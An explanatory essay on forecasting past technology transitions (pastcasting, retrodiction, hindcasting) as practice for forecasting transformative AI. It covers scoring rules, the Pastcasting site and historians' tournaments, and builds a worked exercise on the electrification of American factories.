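# Predicting Past Technology Transitions as Practice for Forecasting Transformative AI

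## What it means to forecast the past, and why AI forecasters might practise it

Forecasting the past means estimating how an earlier development turned out, without knowing the answer, and then checking the estimate against the record. People do it to sharpen their judgment or to measure a forecasting method's errors. It is appealing for people forecasting advanced AI because their most important questions may take years or decades to resolve, while the course of many earlier technologies is already on record.

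A forecaster might be asked to predict, using only what a well-informed person could have known in 1900, what share of the power driving machinery in American factories would be electric in 1920. In 1900, steam engines provided around 80% of the capacity. In most factories, a central engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Electric motors had first driven factory machinery in about 1883 and provided roughly 5% of the capacity, and many of them turned the old shafts in place of the steam engine. *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (Devine, 1982) provides the answer, putting the electric share at 25% in 1909 and 53% in 1919, the nearest year to 1920 in its series.

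Simple rules of thumb would not have given her the right answer. Motors made up about 0.3% of capacity in 1889, and a straight line through the 1889 and 1899 figures reaches only 14% by 1919. If she assumes instead that the share keeps multiplying by the same factor each decade, it passes 100% around 1910. The organiser also needs to define "share" exactly before anyone answers. Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing* puts the same motors at 55% of the 1919 total, because that total includes the engines that drove factories' own generators and leaves out the motors those generators powered.

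### Retrodiction, pastcasting and hindcasting

Retrodiction means stating, with a probability, what happened in the past without knowing the answer. Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Predicting the Past* that historians do something like this all the time, usually without the probability. One historian concluded, without direct evidence, that the quarrel over Britain's First World War debts to the United States ended in 1940. Archives on both sides of the Atlantic later showed that the debts went on causing diplomatic tension for decades. Gill and colleagues would like historians to write down such guesses, with a level of confidence, before the evidence is found. They also propose tournaments in which the organisers hold recently released documents and the participants predict what the documents show. Participants may use everything learned since the events, except the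 documents themselves.

In pastcasting, the forecaster answers an already resolved question from a chosen point before the outcome, the vantage date, and may use only what was available then. Hindcasting, which modellers also call backtesting, applies the same restriction to a forecasting method or model. The analyst runs it on past data, withholds the later data, and measures the errors. The straight line above is a small hindcast that uses figures up to 1899 and misses the 1919 share by 39 percentage points.

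The difference matters in the factory case. Someone today who has never seen the 1919 figure might know that electric motors had reached 78% by 1929. They could use that as a clue in a retrodiction, but using it in a pastcast from 1900 would be cheating. Even if a formula uses no later data, the analyst who chose it may well know some.

### Training a person and testing a method

Pastcasting can be used to train forecasters or to evaluate them. *Introducing Pastcasting*, the post that announced a website of that name, offers it as practice for people who want to get better at forecasting and find the feedback on ordinary forecasting platforms too slow. The benchmark on Epoch AI's *BTF-3* page uses it to measure how well AI agents forecast, rather than to train them. The agents answer 1,907 resolved questions while searching a frozen copy of the internet, and evaluators can score them immediately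 because the answers already exist.

Gill and colleagues hope their tournaments will both test historians' judgment and improve it. These benefits often go together, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. If fifty people work through a hundred questions about old technologies and their scores improve, they may have become better forecasters, or they may have noticed that the organiser likes to pick technologies that took off. To find out which, someone would have to give new questions of a different kind to them and to a similar group who had not practised. Even if the practised group did better, that would not show whether a straight line or an S-shaped curve is the better way to extrapolate adoption. Similarly, finding that one curve had smaller errors than another across two hundred technologies would not show whether people improve with practice.

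The two purposes also call for different designs. A trainee needs the answer soon after each question. An organiser measuring how well someone forecasts unaided should withhold the answers until the end, because feedback would change how that person forecasts during the test. Finding out what caused a difference in accuracy is harder still. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, searched for studies of forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead and found very few with a design, such as a randomised trial, that could show what made some forecasts better than others.

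### Why forecasters of transformative AI get so little feedback

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The term comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) gives a rough definition like this one and a more detailed one. Under the detailed definition, AI would qualify if it could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016. It would also qualify if it could do all the work of human scientists in developing another technology that then transformed the world, or if an AI-centred technology such as autonomous weapons became the main driver of such a change. AI could meet these conditions without having every human ability. Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*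 that most people who encountered the short definition misunderstood it, which is a problem for anyone who has to judge whether transformative AI has arrived.

In the same 2016 post, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. Unless it arrives sooner, nobody can settle that forecast before 2036, and even then a single outcome will be weak evidence about whether 10% was a sensible number. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Their RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, was largely drafted by language models under human direction. The arrival of AGI is a one-time event that has not happened, so no forecaster has a track record on it. Forecasters do get quick answers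 to narrower questions, such as whether a model will pass a given benchmark score by next year, but a good record on those may not carry over to larger, vaguer ones. Studying long-range forecasting directly is also slow, since an experiment on ten-year forecasts takes ten years. By early 2026, some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI laboratories, were publicly predicting AGI within one to four years. If they are right, feedback will come soon, but only with the event itself, which is too late to improve the forecasts people needed for their preparations.

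Forecasters can practise on old technologies without waiting years for results, since they can answer a twenty-year question about factory power and check the outcome the same day.

### Scoring a probability

The outcome teaches her little unless she has said how sure she was. Suppose the organiser turns the factory question into a yes-or-no one: will electric motors make up more than half of the capacity in 1919? She answers 70%. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability, *p*, and the outcome, *y*, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

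Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

The event did happen, so she scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it had not happened, she would have scored (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question always gets 0.25. The organiser averages the scores over many questions. Scores in the literature can differ by a factor of two, because Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for both possible outcomes. That formula would give 0.18 and 0.98 for the same two results. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) uses it with the sign reversed.

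The reason for squaring has to do with honesty. Suppose she believes that the chance is 70% but thinks of reporting 90%, to look bold. By her own lights she should then expect a score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. If she reports 70% she should expect 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, which is better. In general, a forecaster who believes *p* and reports *x* expects a score of

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*x* − *p*)²

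and the second term disappears only when *x* equals *p*. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, call a scoring rule proper if no other report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. The Brier score is strictly proper. Merely counting right and wrong calls is proper but not strictly so, since a forecaster who believes 70% can expect the same result whether she reports 51% or 99%. The plain, unsquared distance between forecast and outcome is not proper at all. With a belief of 70%, an honest report costs 0.42 on average and a report of 100% costs only 0.30, so a trainee who practised under that rule would learn to exaggerate.

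Other strictly proper rules exist, and the choice among them can change which forecaster scores best. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and it is infinite if that probability was zero. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared daily solar flare forecasts from several institutions. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 to 0.193, but its logarithmic score was infinite because it had at least once given zero probability to an outcome that then occurred. Forecasters of rare and very large events may reasonably prefer the logarithmic score because it is harsher.

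An average score does not show why a forecaster did well or badly. Calibration means that stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. For example, three forecasters might estimate the chance that each of ten old technologies captured half its market within twenty years. Five succeeded, but the forecasters do not know which. Ann says 50% for all ten. Ben says 80% for five, of which four succeeded, and 20% for the rest, of which one succeeded. Cleo says 60% for each success and 40% for each failure.

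| Forecaster | Miscalibration (lower is better) | Discrimination (higher is better) | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Cleo | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The columns follow a decomposition that Dimitriadis and colleagues use, in which the mean score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus the uncertainty of the questions, here 0.25. Ann is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone choose among the ten technologies. Ben and Cleo tie, but they need different help. Cleo can already tell the successes from the failures and only has to move her probabilities closer to 0 and 1, which a few rounds of feedback might teach her. Ben's probabilities are already well calibrated, so he can improve only by learning more about the technologies.

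None of this can be judged from a single forecast, which is one more reason why the arrival of transformative AI will not be enough to show who forecasts well. Scores on different sets of questions can't be compared directly either. As Muehlhauser observes, anyone can look well calibrated by giving 50% to each toss of a fair coin. A score on historical questions therefore needs a baseline on the same questions, and the crude straight line from 1899 could serve as the first one.

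### What the practice depends on

A forecaster or method may score well on the past and beat the baseline. Whether this means anything for AI depends on three questions.

A forecaster may not be fully blind to a past outcome. Someone who has never seen the figure of 53% still knows that electricity succeeded. People who know an outcome tend to judge it more predictable than it was, and this hindsight bias can make a lucky guess feel like sound reasoning. Leakage is any route by which information from after the vantage date affects a forecast, including through the analyst who chose the method.

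The past cases chosen for practice may be unrepresentative. People remember electrification because it succeeded, and a set of questions made up of such successes would train people to expect rapid adoption and make any method that projects growth look better than it is. People also disagree about whether AI is comparable to these technologies. Electricity took decades to produce measurable gains in productivity. Sarma and colleagues discuss this precedent alongside the argument that AI systems might speed up their own adoption, in which case the older pattern could mislead forecasters.

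Forecasting past transitions could help with forecasting AI in two ways, and either benefit could exist without the other. Practice on factories and motors may improve a trainee's judgment about AI, though the evidence and the pace of change may be quite different. Testing a method on earlier technologies may also give a fair idea of how large its errors on AI will be.

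## How blind practice on resolved questions is run

Anyone can try forecasting the past on the Pastcasting website, which opened in 2022. Its questions come from Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, two public platforms where people post probabilities for future events and the operators later record what happened. Every question on Pastcasting has already resolved, but users are not supposed to know the outcome.

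### A session on the Pastcasting website

The forecaster sees a question and a vantage date from before anyone knew the answer. If she already knows how the question resolved, she presses a button to skip it. Otherwise she researches it with the site's own search engine, enters a probability, and immediately learns the outcome and her score. She can also compete with friends who answer the same questions at the same time.

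The search engine has to find useful pages without revealing the answer. It first uses an ordinary search service to find pages dated no later than the vantage date. But a page can be edited and keep its old date. For example, an article from March about an election campaign might be updated in November to name the winner. The site therefore passes the results through the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of web pages. This second step is much slower, and according to *Introducing Pastcasting*, some users work directly from the first results.

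The skip button relies on users' honesty. When a reader asked what would stop people from pretending not to know an answer, the makers replied that they had no general solution and meant the site mainly for training and for competing against people you trust. Relying on honesty is reasonable for training, since trainees who cheat mostly harm themselves, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whose forecasts to believe.

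### Scoring against the crowd

The site compares each forecast with the one the original crowd had made at the time. The score is

ln(*p* / *c*)

where *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and *c* is the probability that the crowd gave to it. Unlike with the Brier score, higher is better. Suppose the crowd stood at 60% and she says 80%. If the event happens, she earns ln(0.8/0.6) = +0.29. If it doesn't, she had left only 20% for that outcome while the crowd had left 40%, so she gets ln(0.2/0.4) = −0.69. The table shows what other forecasts would have earned against the same crowd.

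| Her forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.18 | +0.22 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | +0.29 | −0.69 |
| 95% | +0.46 | −2.08 |

A forecaster who disagrees with the crowd outscores it only if she is right often enough. When she says 80% and the crowd says 60%, she matches the crowd's score on average if such events happen about 71% of the time. She scores about 0.09 higher per question on average if her 80% is accurate, and about 0.10 lower if the crowd's 60% is accurate.

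Like the plain logarithmic score, the rule is strictly proper, because it equals ln(*p*) − ln(*c*) and nothing she reports can change the crowd's term, ln(*c*). It also gives her no reward for easy questions such as coin tosses, where she and the crowd will both have said 50%.

Comparing a pastcaster's score with the crowd's is not entirely fair to the crowd, whose members forecast before the outcome was known. A pastcaster may faintly remember a headline about it, which can raise her score and be mistaken for good judgment. Exercises on older subjects, such as factory power in 1900, would need a different baseline because there were no forecasting platforms then.

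### Why its makers built it, and what users thought

Pastcasting grew out of a struggling forecasting project. Eli Lifland, Aaron Ho and Misha Yagudin founded Sage in 2022, planning to build a forecasting platform and pay a team to answer questions that mattered for research. *Quantified Intuitions* (2022), the post that announced a wider set of practice apps, reports that Sage's staff found it hard to write resolvable questions about the main disagreements in AI governance, and that talented forecasters had little time. Sage turned to practice apps instead. Old questions avoid the first problem because somebody has already written and settled them, but they are not the questions Sage originally wanted answered.

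The makers argue that choosing questions that resolve soon doesn't fully solve the problem of slow feedback on ordinary platforms, because such questions often feel less important and may differ systematically from long-range ones. The platforms' scoring also encourages constant updating and often rewards whoever reacts first to news.

Pastcasting lets forecasters practise without waiting for questions to resolve, but it has no twenty-year questions about technology. Its questions come from Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, which both started in 2015, so any that had resolved by the time Pastcasting opened could have run for about seven years at most.

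The other alternative is calibration training, in which people typically answer trivia questions and say how sure they are. The makers see this as practice in one skill, putting numbers on one's confidence. It does not teach people to extrapolate trends, think of considerations on either side, decide which news sources to trust, or choose a reference class (the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a frequency for the new one). There is also usually no crowd to compare oneself with. This is a convincing description of what forecasters do, but the makers offered no data on whether pastcasting makes people better at it.

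Users' comments were friendly, but few came from people who had used the site much. One said that people who forecast a lot should perhaps spend an hour a day on it. Another had tried it a little and preferred live platforms and betting. This user found it hard to search for the kind of information they normally relied on, and their starting estimates went wrong because they would remember that something had happened but not that it happened after the question's deadline. They also couldn't tell whether pastcasting was helping them more than ordinary forecasting would. A reader of the Sage post found some questions, such as which film won a prize, not very interesting to pastcast.

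A more serious report came from a user who found the answer in the descriptions of two out of 30 questions. The user at first refused to believe one of them, reasoning that nobody would include a question that revealed its own answer. Two such questions in thirty could easily outweigh a real difference in skill. A forecaster who reads the answer and says 99% against a crowd at 60% scores 0.50. Two of these questions add as much to her score as eleven on which she rightly says 80% against the same crowd.

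### Hiding the answers on Metaculus

A forecaster can also practise without a special website by choosing a Metaculus category with plenty of questions, filtering for the resolved ones, and hiding the outcomes with a few lines of CSS, applied through a browser extension such as Stylus. One person who practised this way had tried calibration games but felt that they didn't capture what it is like to predict things one cares about. They already knew some of the Metaculus answers, but for many other questions they were unsure exactly how events had played out, which was enough for calibration practice. There were fewer questions than they had hoped, but still enough for a good exercise.

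This method has no vantage date, so it is closer to retrodiction than to pastcasting. To practise looking ahead, the forecaster would have to use only information available by a chosen date and avoid ordinary web searches, which would probably reveal the outcome.

### Retrodiction tournaments

In December 2025, Gill and colleagues proposed tournaments for experts on the past in an *American Historical Review* article. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who is known for studying expert forecasts, co-wrote it. They modeled the tournaments on a series of forecasting tournaments from the 1980s and 1990s in which experts made nearly 30,000 predictions about world events.

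In the historical version, the organisers would tell the participants something about the context of each newly released document. The participants would predict what it shows, say how confident they are, and explain their reasons, assumptions and methods. They could choose from a short list of answers or respond freely. A short list is much easier to score, because a free answer can be wrong in many ways and somebody has to judge how wrong it is. The event could take place online or as a conference session, with an optional public leaderboard, and non-experts could enter too.

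The explanations would help the organisers work out which habits of thought are associated with accuracy. In the earlier tournaments, experts who drew on many different ideas showed modest foresight, while those who explained everything through one big idea did no better than random guessing. Nobody knows whether the same holds for predicting the past. Gill and colleagues don't expect historians to be especially accurate. They cite a study of forecasts about social trends in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, in which social scientists did no better than a sample of ordinary Americans.

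Historians can also do this on their own. They can add a paragraph of testable predictions to an article, publish their predictions before going to the archive, or look for guesses in other people's books and check them when new evidence appears. Guesses in published books are often too vague to test, and the writers rarely say how confident they were. The evidence needed to check a new prediction may also never appear, since wars destroy archives and some people write little down. Scheduled releases reduce this risk. Britain's National Archives withholds many government files for twenty years, and historians tend to know which files are closed but not what is in them. A tournament avoids the risk because the organisers already have the documents.

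Gill and colleagues have also described a pilot project to test up to 300 retrodictions about human rights, nuclear proliferation and sovereign debt, partly through tournaments. They have apparently not published any results from it.

### What historians might object to

Some historians may object that the past is so irregular that few predictions would be accurate and the lessons of one case would not apply to the next. Gill and colleagues reply that nobody knows this yet. Some people are consistently better than others at forecasting the future, and only a test can show whether the same is true of the past. This is a good reason to run the test, but it does not address whether the lessons of one case apply to another. Someone who is good at guessing what is in a Treasury file may not be good at guessing what is in a Foreign Office one, let alone at forecasting a new technology.

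Historians already revise their books and correct one another when archives open, so critics may also feel that the profession does all this already. The authors accept part of this objection, and some of them have used new archival material this way. But they argue that historians seldom revise their own earlier work, and often don't say what they got wrong when they do. The corrections cover only some of the mistaken guesses, and there is little discussion of why those guesses failed. Their strongest point seems to be that a finished book usually doesn't show what its author expected to find before going to the archive, while a written prediction with a probability attached does.

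Other historians may not want to be wrong in public. The authors answer that historians already make such guesses implicitly and have them refuted by colleagues. They also suggest that scholars with rival interpretations agree in advance on which predictions would count for or against each side, so that a new document could settle part of their disagreement.

### Filling a gap and looking ahead

A historian guessing what is in a closed file can reason backwards from later events, but a pastcaster has to project forward from the vantage date, as people forecasting AI do. Document tournaments might teach them to weigh evidence and state their confidence, but would give them little practice in judging how long a trend will last.

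A forecaster looking ahead from a past date also needs to know which later ideas she may use. *Retrospective forecasting*, an essay about applying forecasting to history, considers the Confederacy's chances of winning the American Civil War on the eve of the Battle of Gettysburg in 1863. The forecaster may use only facts available in June 1863, but she may combine them with today's understanding of how the world works. If she wants to know how the odds looked to people at the time, she has to set aside the modern understanding as well. In the factory example, the same choice determines whether a forecaster placed in 1900 may use the S-shaped adoption curve, which researchers studied closely only decades later. When the practice is for forecasting AI, it makes sense to allow the curve, since she will have it when she makes those forecasts.

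The essay mentions a study that inferred the Confederacy's odds of victory from the price of its bonds in Amsterdam, defining victory as being able to repay its debts. Prices like these could substitute for crowd forecasts on some old questions that have none.

Unlike pastcasting, the exercise in the essay is for people who already know what happened and want to learn which theories of the world to trust. By Bayes' theorem, an outcome supports one theory over another to the extent that the first made it more likely. If one theory of adoption gave a 60% chance that American factories would be mostly electric by 1919, and a rival gave 20%, someone who started out undecided between them should put 75% on the first after learning that the factories were. That result is only as good as the 60% and the 20%, and a person who knows the outcome can easily adjust those numbers without noticing. Blind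 forecasters could supply more trustworthy ones.

Weather forecasters have practised on past events for about 25 years. Page and Magsig describe the Weather Event Simulator, a low-cost computer that every office of the US National Weather Service received in autumn 2001. Its software replays the data from a past weather event as if they were arriving live, while the trainee decides when to issue warnings. Local offices also save data from their own storms for later use. Unlike on Pastcasting, where the forecaster answers from a single date, the trainee has to keep revising as the date advances. A technology exercise could work the same way, showing the forecaster the 1889 figures for electric motors first and the 1899 figures only after she had made a forecast.

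### Whether it makes people better forecasters

Nobody seems to have measured whether pastcasting improves people's forecasts. The National Weather Service calls its simulator a powerful training tool, but it is not an independent judge, and forecasting storms that last a few hours is very different from forecasting technologies that spread over decades. Experiments on other kinds of training, such as calibration exercises, don't test pastcasting. The method has helped at least one AI agent. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes an agent that was developed mostly on resolved questions and ranked first of 163 bots in a live Metaculus tournament.

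A simple trial could answer the user who wondered whether pastcasting was any better than ordinary forecasting. Researchers would randomly assign volunteers to spend the same number of hours either pastcasting or forecasting live questions, then score both groups on new questions about the future. Until someone runs such a trial, the case for pastcasting as training rests on the general idea that people learn faster when they get quick feedback.

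### Nothing yet for technology transitions

There also seems to be no practice scheme built on technology transitions. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, came close to one while investigating sudden jumps in technological progress. Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, explains that the group could either describe how past technologies had progressed or ask how well it would have predicted that progress at the time.

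The two approaches often give the same answer, but not always. Steamships were crossing the Atlantic faster and faster, and when aeroplanes arrived it was unclear whether this progress was linear or exponential. Later voyages showed that it was linear, and at that rate ships would have needed about 500 years to match the first transatlantic flight. A forecaster at the time might well have assumed exponential progress, and the flight would then have come much less than 500 years ahead of her forecast. The second transatlantic telegraph cable, as measured, improved on the first by nearly as much as the first had improved on sending letters by ship. But the first cable had worked very badly, and the second only performed as well as a good cable of its day. People at the time would have asked how soon someone would lay a cable that worked properly, and they could not have answered that by extrapolating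 from the earlier data.

Korzekwa thought simulated predictions might be more valuable for forecasting, but the group mostly chose description. Other researchers could reuse descriptions more easily and compare them across technologies, and a description is a natural starting point for testing forecasting methods later. Simulation also meant imagining what a forecaster would have said, for example about weapons just before the invention of the nuclear bomb, and Korzekwa considered this too subjective for outsiders to check.

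Blind practice would largely remove that last difficulty, because the organisers could ask real people and record their answers. They would need participants who don't know how the technology turned out, and evidence that stops at the vantage date.

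## Building an exercise from electrification or computing

The electrification of American factories makes a good first exercise. Economists have reconstructed its statistics decade by decade, and engineers argued about it in print at the time, so an organiser can find both the answers and the evidence that a well-informed person would have had. The economist Paul David made the case famous in his short 1990 article "The Dynamo and the Computer". Computers were then doing less for productivity than people had hoped, and David pointed out that the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity, had been just as slow to raise it. Pethokoukis (2023), in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, uses the same comparison to explain why AI had not yet shown up in the productivity figures.

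The exercise below places the forecaster on 31 December 1900 and asks her eight questions about the following three decades.

### The historical record

The factory figures come from Devine's 1982 report, which takes its productivity indexes from the economist John Kendrick.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Steam engines driving machinery directly (million horsepower) | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
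|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 4.6 | 126.8 | 77.5 |
| 1899 | 5% | 8.0 | 146.2 | 69.9 |
| 1909 | 25% | 12.0 | 166.5 | 59.4 |
| 1919 | 53% | 11.5 | 186.6 | 48.9 |
| 1929 | 78% | 6.9 | 321.5 | 74.5 |

Steam power in factories kept growing long after electricity had begun to replace it. Factories had 50% more steam power in 1909 than in 1899, although steam's share of their total power had fallen.

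The real price of electricity fell slowly at first. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports declines of 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902, 6.8% a year over the next decade, and 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. The last two rates imply that the 1920 price was about a fifth of the 1902 price. The Census Bureau's *Use of Electric Energy* gives national consumption as 6 billion kilowatt-hours in 1902, 25 billion in 1912, 57 billion in 1920 and 116 billion in 1930. Only 3% of homes had electric lighting at the turn of the century, and the share did not reach half until the 1920s.

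### Why the productivity gains took four decades

Edison opened the first central power stations in 1881. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) found that total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, and then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929.

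In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) attributes much of the delay to how factories used their motors. At first they replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. In textile mills, one large motor might drive more than a thousand looms. This could save fuel, but fuel for power was usually only 0.5% to 3% of the cost of making a product, so even a large saving did little to lower the total.

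From the 1890s, some factories adopted group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. They could stop one department without stopping the rest, and typically burned 20% to 25% less coal. The larger gains came with unit drive, which gave every machine its own motor. Managers no longer had to line machines up under a shaft, so they could arrange them in the order of the work. Removing the shafts also made room overhead for travelling cranes, and buildings could be lighter because their roofs carried less weight. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers who often got 20% or 30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers.

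Unit drive did not become the usual method until after the First World War. One reason, which David stressed in 1990, is that the old factories still worked and replacing them did not pay. Factories that adopted group drive also tended to add motors without removing the older equipment, which helps explain why output per unit of capital kept falling until 1919. Machine tools were another obstacle because their makers had designed them for belts. An engineer was calling for a complete redesign in 1904, but a 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the machine as only a trend.

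Cheap purchased electricity also came late. The share of factory motor capacity that ran on it rose from 36% in 1909 to 57% in 1919. Unit drive depended on cheap motors and current, because the individual motors often needed five to seven times the total capacity of one motor driving the same machines as a group. Each motor had to be large enough for its own machine's heaviest load, while the machines in a group rarely all needed full power at once.

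Other things changed in the 1920s besides electricity. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. David and Wright think that employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer, and that these practices and electrification reinforced each other. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing, which suggests a common cause, but that cause could be higher wages, since they also rose across industry. Output per unit of capital rose more in the industries that electrified more, which is better evidence that electricity contributed. Management was also changing. Ford cut the time from ore in the mine to finished car from 14 days to 3.4 in the early 1920s, partly by buying its suppliers.

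Some researchers doubt that the benefits were so slow to arrive. *Powering Up productivity*, which uses distance from early hydroelectric plants to estimate the effects of electricity, finds that labour productivity rose quickly and stayed higher. This need not conflict with the national figures. Motors went from 5% to 25% of factory power between 1899 and 1909, so if each factory gained 25% as soon as it electrified, electrification would have raised the national average by only about 5%. That would be hard to see in a total rise of 14%.

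A forecaster could therefore correctly predict what electricity would do for a factory but be off by twenty years on when the effects would be noticeable nationwide.

### The packet of documents

She receives a packet of documents published before the vantage date. Devine's history, which draws mainly on engineering journals, supplies a first list:

- Louis Bell's 1891 lecture on electricity as a rival to steam. Small users could already save money with a motor, at a common charge of $6 per horsepower per month. Large factories generally could not, unless they could bring in cheap power from a distance.
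- An 1891 article by H. C. Spaulding, who argued that long shafts wasted power and that each group of machines should have its own motor.
- An 1892 account of General Electric's works at Schenectady, where 43 motors turned about a mile of shafting.
- An 1895 paper by Crocker and two colleagues, with the discussion that followed. Some engineers already held what the paper called "the extreme view", that every tool should have a motor. One speaker said that any saving in power was trivial beside the other advantages.
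- An 1897 article on two new factories designed around electric drive.
- A Westinghouse sales pamphlet from 1898.

The organiser has to leave out Crocker's summary, with its gains of 20% or 30%, because it appeared in January 1901, a month after the vantage date. A forecaster who had read it would probably give a higher chance of rapid productivity growth. The organiser also has to leave out the engineer G. S. Dunn's 1904 remark that the only question left was what kind of motor drive to use.

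This list is too favourable to electricity. Devine was explaining why motors won, so he quoted people who had predicted this. During the 1890s, most engineers advised against individual motors except on the largest machines, and the packet should include at least one of these engineers. A safer method is to include every article on factory power that one journal published between, say, 1895 and 1900. Someone who does not know the outcome could also choose the documents.

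The packet includes a sheet of statistics with the 1889 and 1899 rows of the table above. Strictly, this breaks the rules, because nobody in 1900 could have read those percentages, which Devine based on a dissertation that Richard DuBoff completed in 1964. Supplying them still seems reasonable, since a forecaster without them would mostly be guessing about the present, but the organiser should tell her where they came from.

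### The questions and how they resolve

Factory statistics exist for years ending in 9, so the "ten-year" questions about factories really look ahead nine years.

| | Question | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Will electric motors make up at least 20% of factory power in 1909? | 10 years |
| 2 | Will output per hour worked be at least 20% higher in 1909 than in 1899? | 10 years |
| 3 | Will more than half of homes have electric lighting at the end of 1910? | 10 years |
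| 4 | Will the real price of electric power in 1912 be at least a third below its 1902 level? | 10 years |
| 5 | Will electric motors make up more than half of factory power in 1919? | 20 years |
| 6 | Will output per hour worked be at least 20% higher in 1919 than in 1909? | 20 years |
| 7 | Will steam engines that drive machinery directly have more capacity in 1929 than in 1899? | 30 years |
| 8 | Will output per hour worked be at least 50% higher in 1929 than in 1919? | 30 years |

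Each question needs a definition and a named source, which the organiser fixes before anyone answers.

**Factory power** means the rated horsepower of the machines that drive manufacturing equipment in the United States. The electric share is the capacity of all electric motors divided by the combined capacity of those motors and the steam engines, turbines, combustion engines and water wheels that drive machinery directly. Engines that only turn generators do not count. The answers to questions 1, 5 and 7 come from Devine's 1982 table. Using the alternative total mentioned earlier, which gives an electric share of 55% for 1919, would not change any of the answers.

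Rated capacity can differ from power used. A factory that replaced one 100-horsepower group motor with individual motors might report 500 to 700 horsepower afterwards while doing the same work. This change must have caused some of the increase in the electric share by 1929, so a rule worded only as "share of power" would be open to dispute.

**Output per hour** means Kendrick's index for manufacturing, as Devine prints it. It counts the hours of office staff as well as production workers.

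**Homes with electric lighting** means occupied dwellings that use it, not houses that are wired but have no supply or are merely on a street with a power line. The Census Bureau's consumption series can't be used to answer this question because it measures kilowatt-hours rather than homes and has no residential figures before 1912. The answer for 1910 is clear without an exact figure because the share did not pass half until the next decade, but a question about 1920 would need a proper count.

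**The price of electric power** is the hardest to define. Bell's charge for running motors in 1891 works out at about 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, while households around 1900 were paying up to 17 cents. Official retail prices cannot be used for this period because the company data that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1939) used to calculate them begin in March 1923. The same publication reports revenue per kilowatt-hour, but that can fall just because customers on a sliding tariff use more. For this exercise, "price" means the real price of electric power as David reports it, and the 6.8% annual fall after 1902 resolves question 4.

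The organiser should collect all eight forecasts before revealing any answers, because learning that motors reached 25% in 1909 would make the 1919 question much easier. A second round, for training, could start from 1904, when the electric share had reached about 11%. A straight line through the 1899 and 1904 figures gives just under 30% for 1919, twice the earlier projection but still far too low.

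### Forecasts and scores

The forecasts in the next table are invented for illustration. The projection column continues the existing trend, which for most questions means a straight line through the 1889 and 1899 figures. For homes, the line starts from zero in 1879, when the carbon-filament lamp appeared. For prices, the projection continues the average annual fall of 1.3%. That average includes data up to 1902, so a strict organiser would recalculate it with 1900 as the last year.

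| Question | Trend projection | What happened | Her forecast (invented) | Her Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Motors at least 20%, 1909 | 9% | Yes: 25% | 55% | 0.20 |
| 2. Output per hour up 20%, 1899–1909 | +13% | No: +14% | 40% | 0.16 |
| 3. Over half of homes lit, 1910 | 5% | No | 10% | 0.01 |
| 4. Power a third cheaper, 1902–1912 | −12% | Yes: about −50% | 60% | 0.16 |
| 5. Motors over half, 1919 | 14% | Yes: 53% | 70% | 0.09 |
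| 6. Output per hour up 20%, 1909–1919 | +12% | No: +12% | 55% | 0.30 |
| 7. More steam in 1929 than in 1899 | 18 million hp | No: 6.9 million hp | 35% | 0.12 |
| 8. Output per hour up 50%, 1919–1929 | +10% | Yes: +72% | 30% | 0.49 |

Her average is 0.19, better than the 0.25 she would get by answering 50% every time.

To compare her with the baselines, the organiser has to turn their projections into probabilities. One simple rule is to give "yes" 90% if the projection meets the question's condition and 10% if it does not. The no-change baseline projects that everything stays at its last known level, so its probability of "yes" is 10% on all eight questions. It is right on four and scores 0.41. The trend baseline differs only on question 7, where it wrongly projects much more steam, which raises its score to 0.51.

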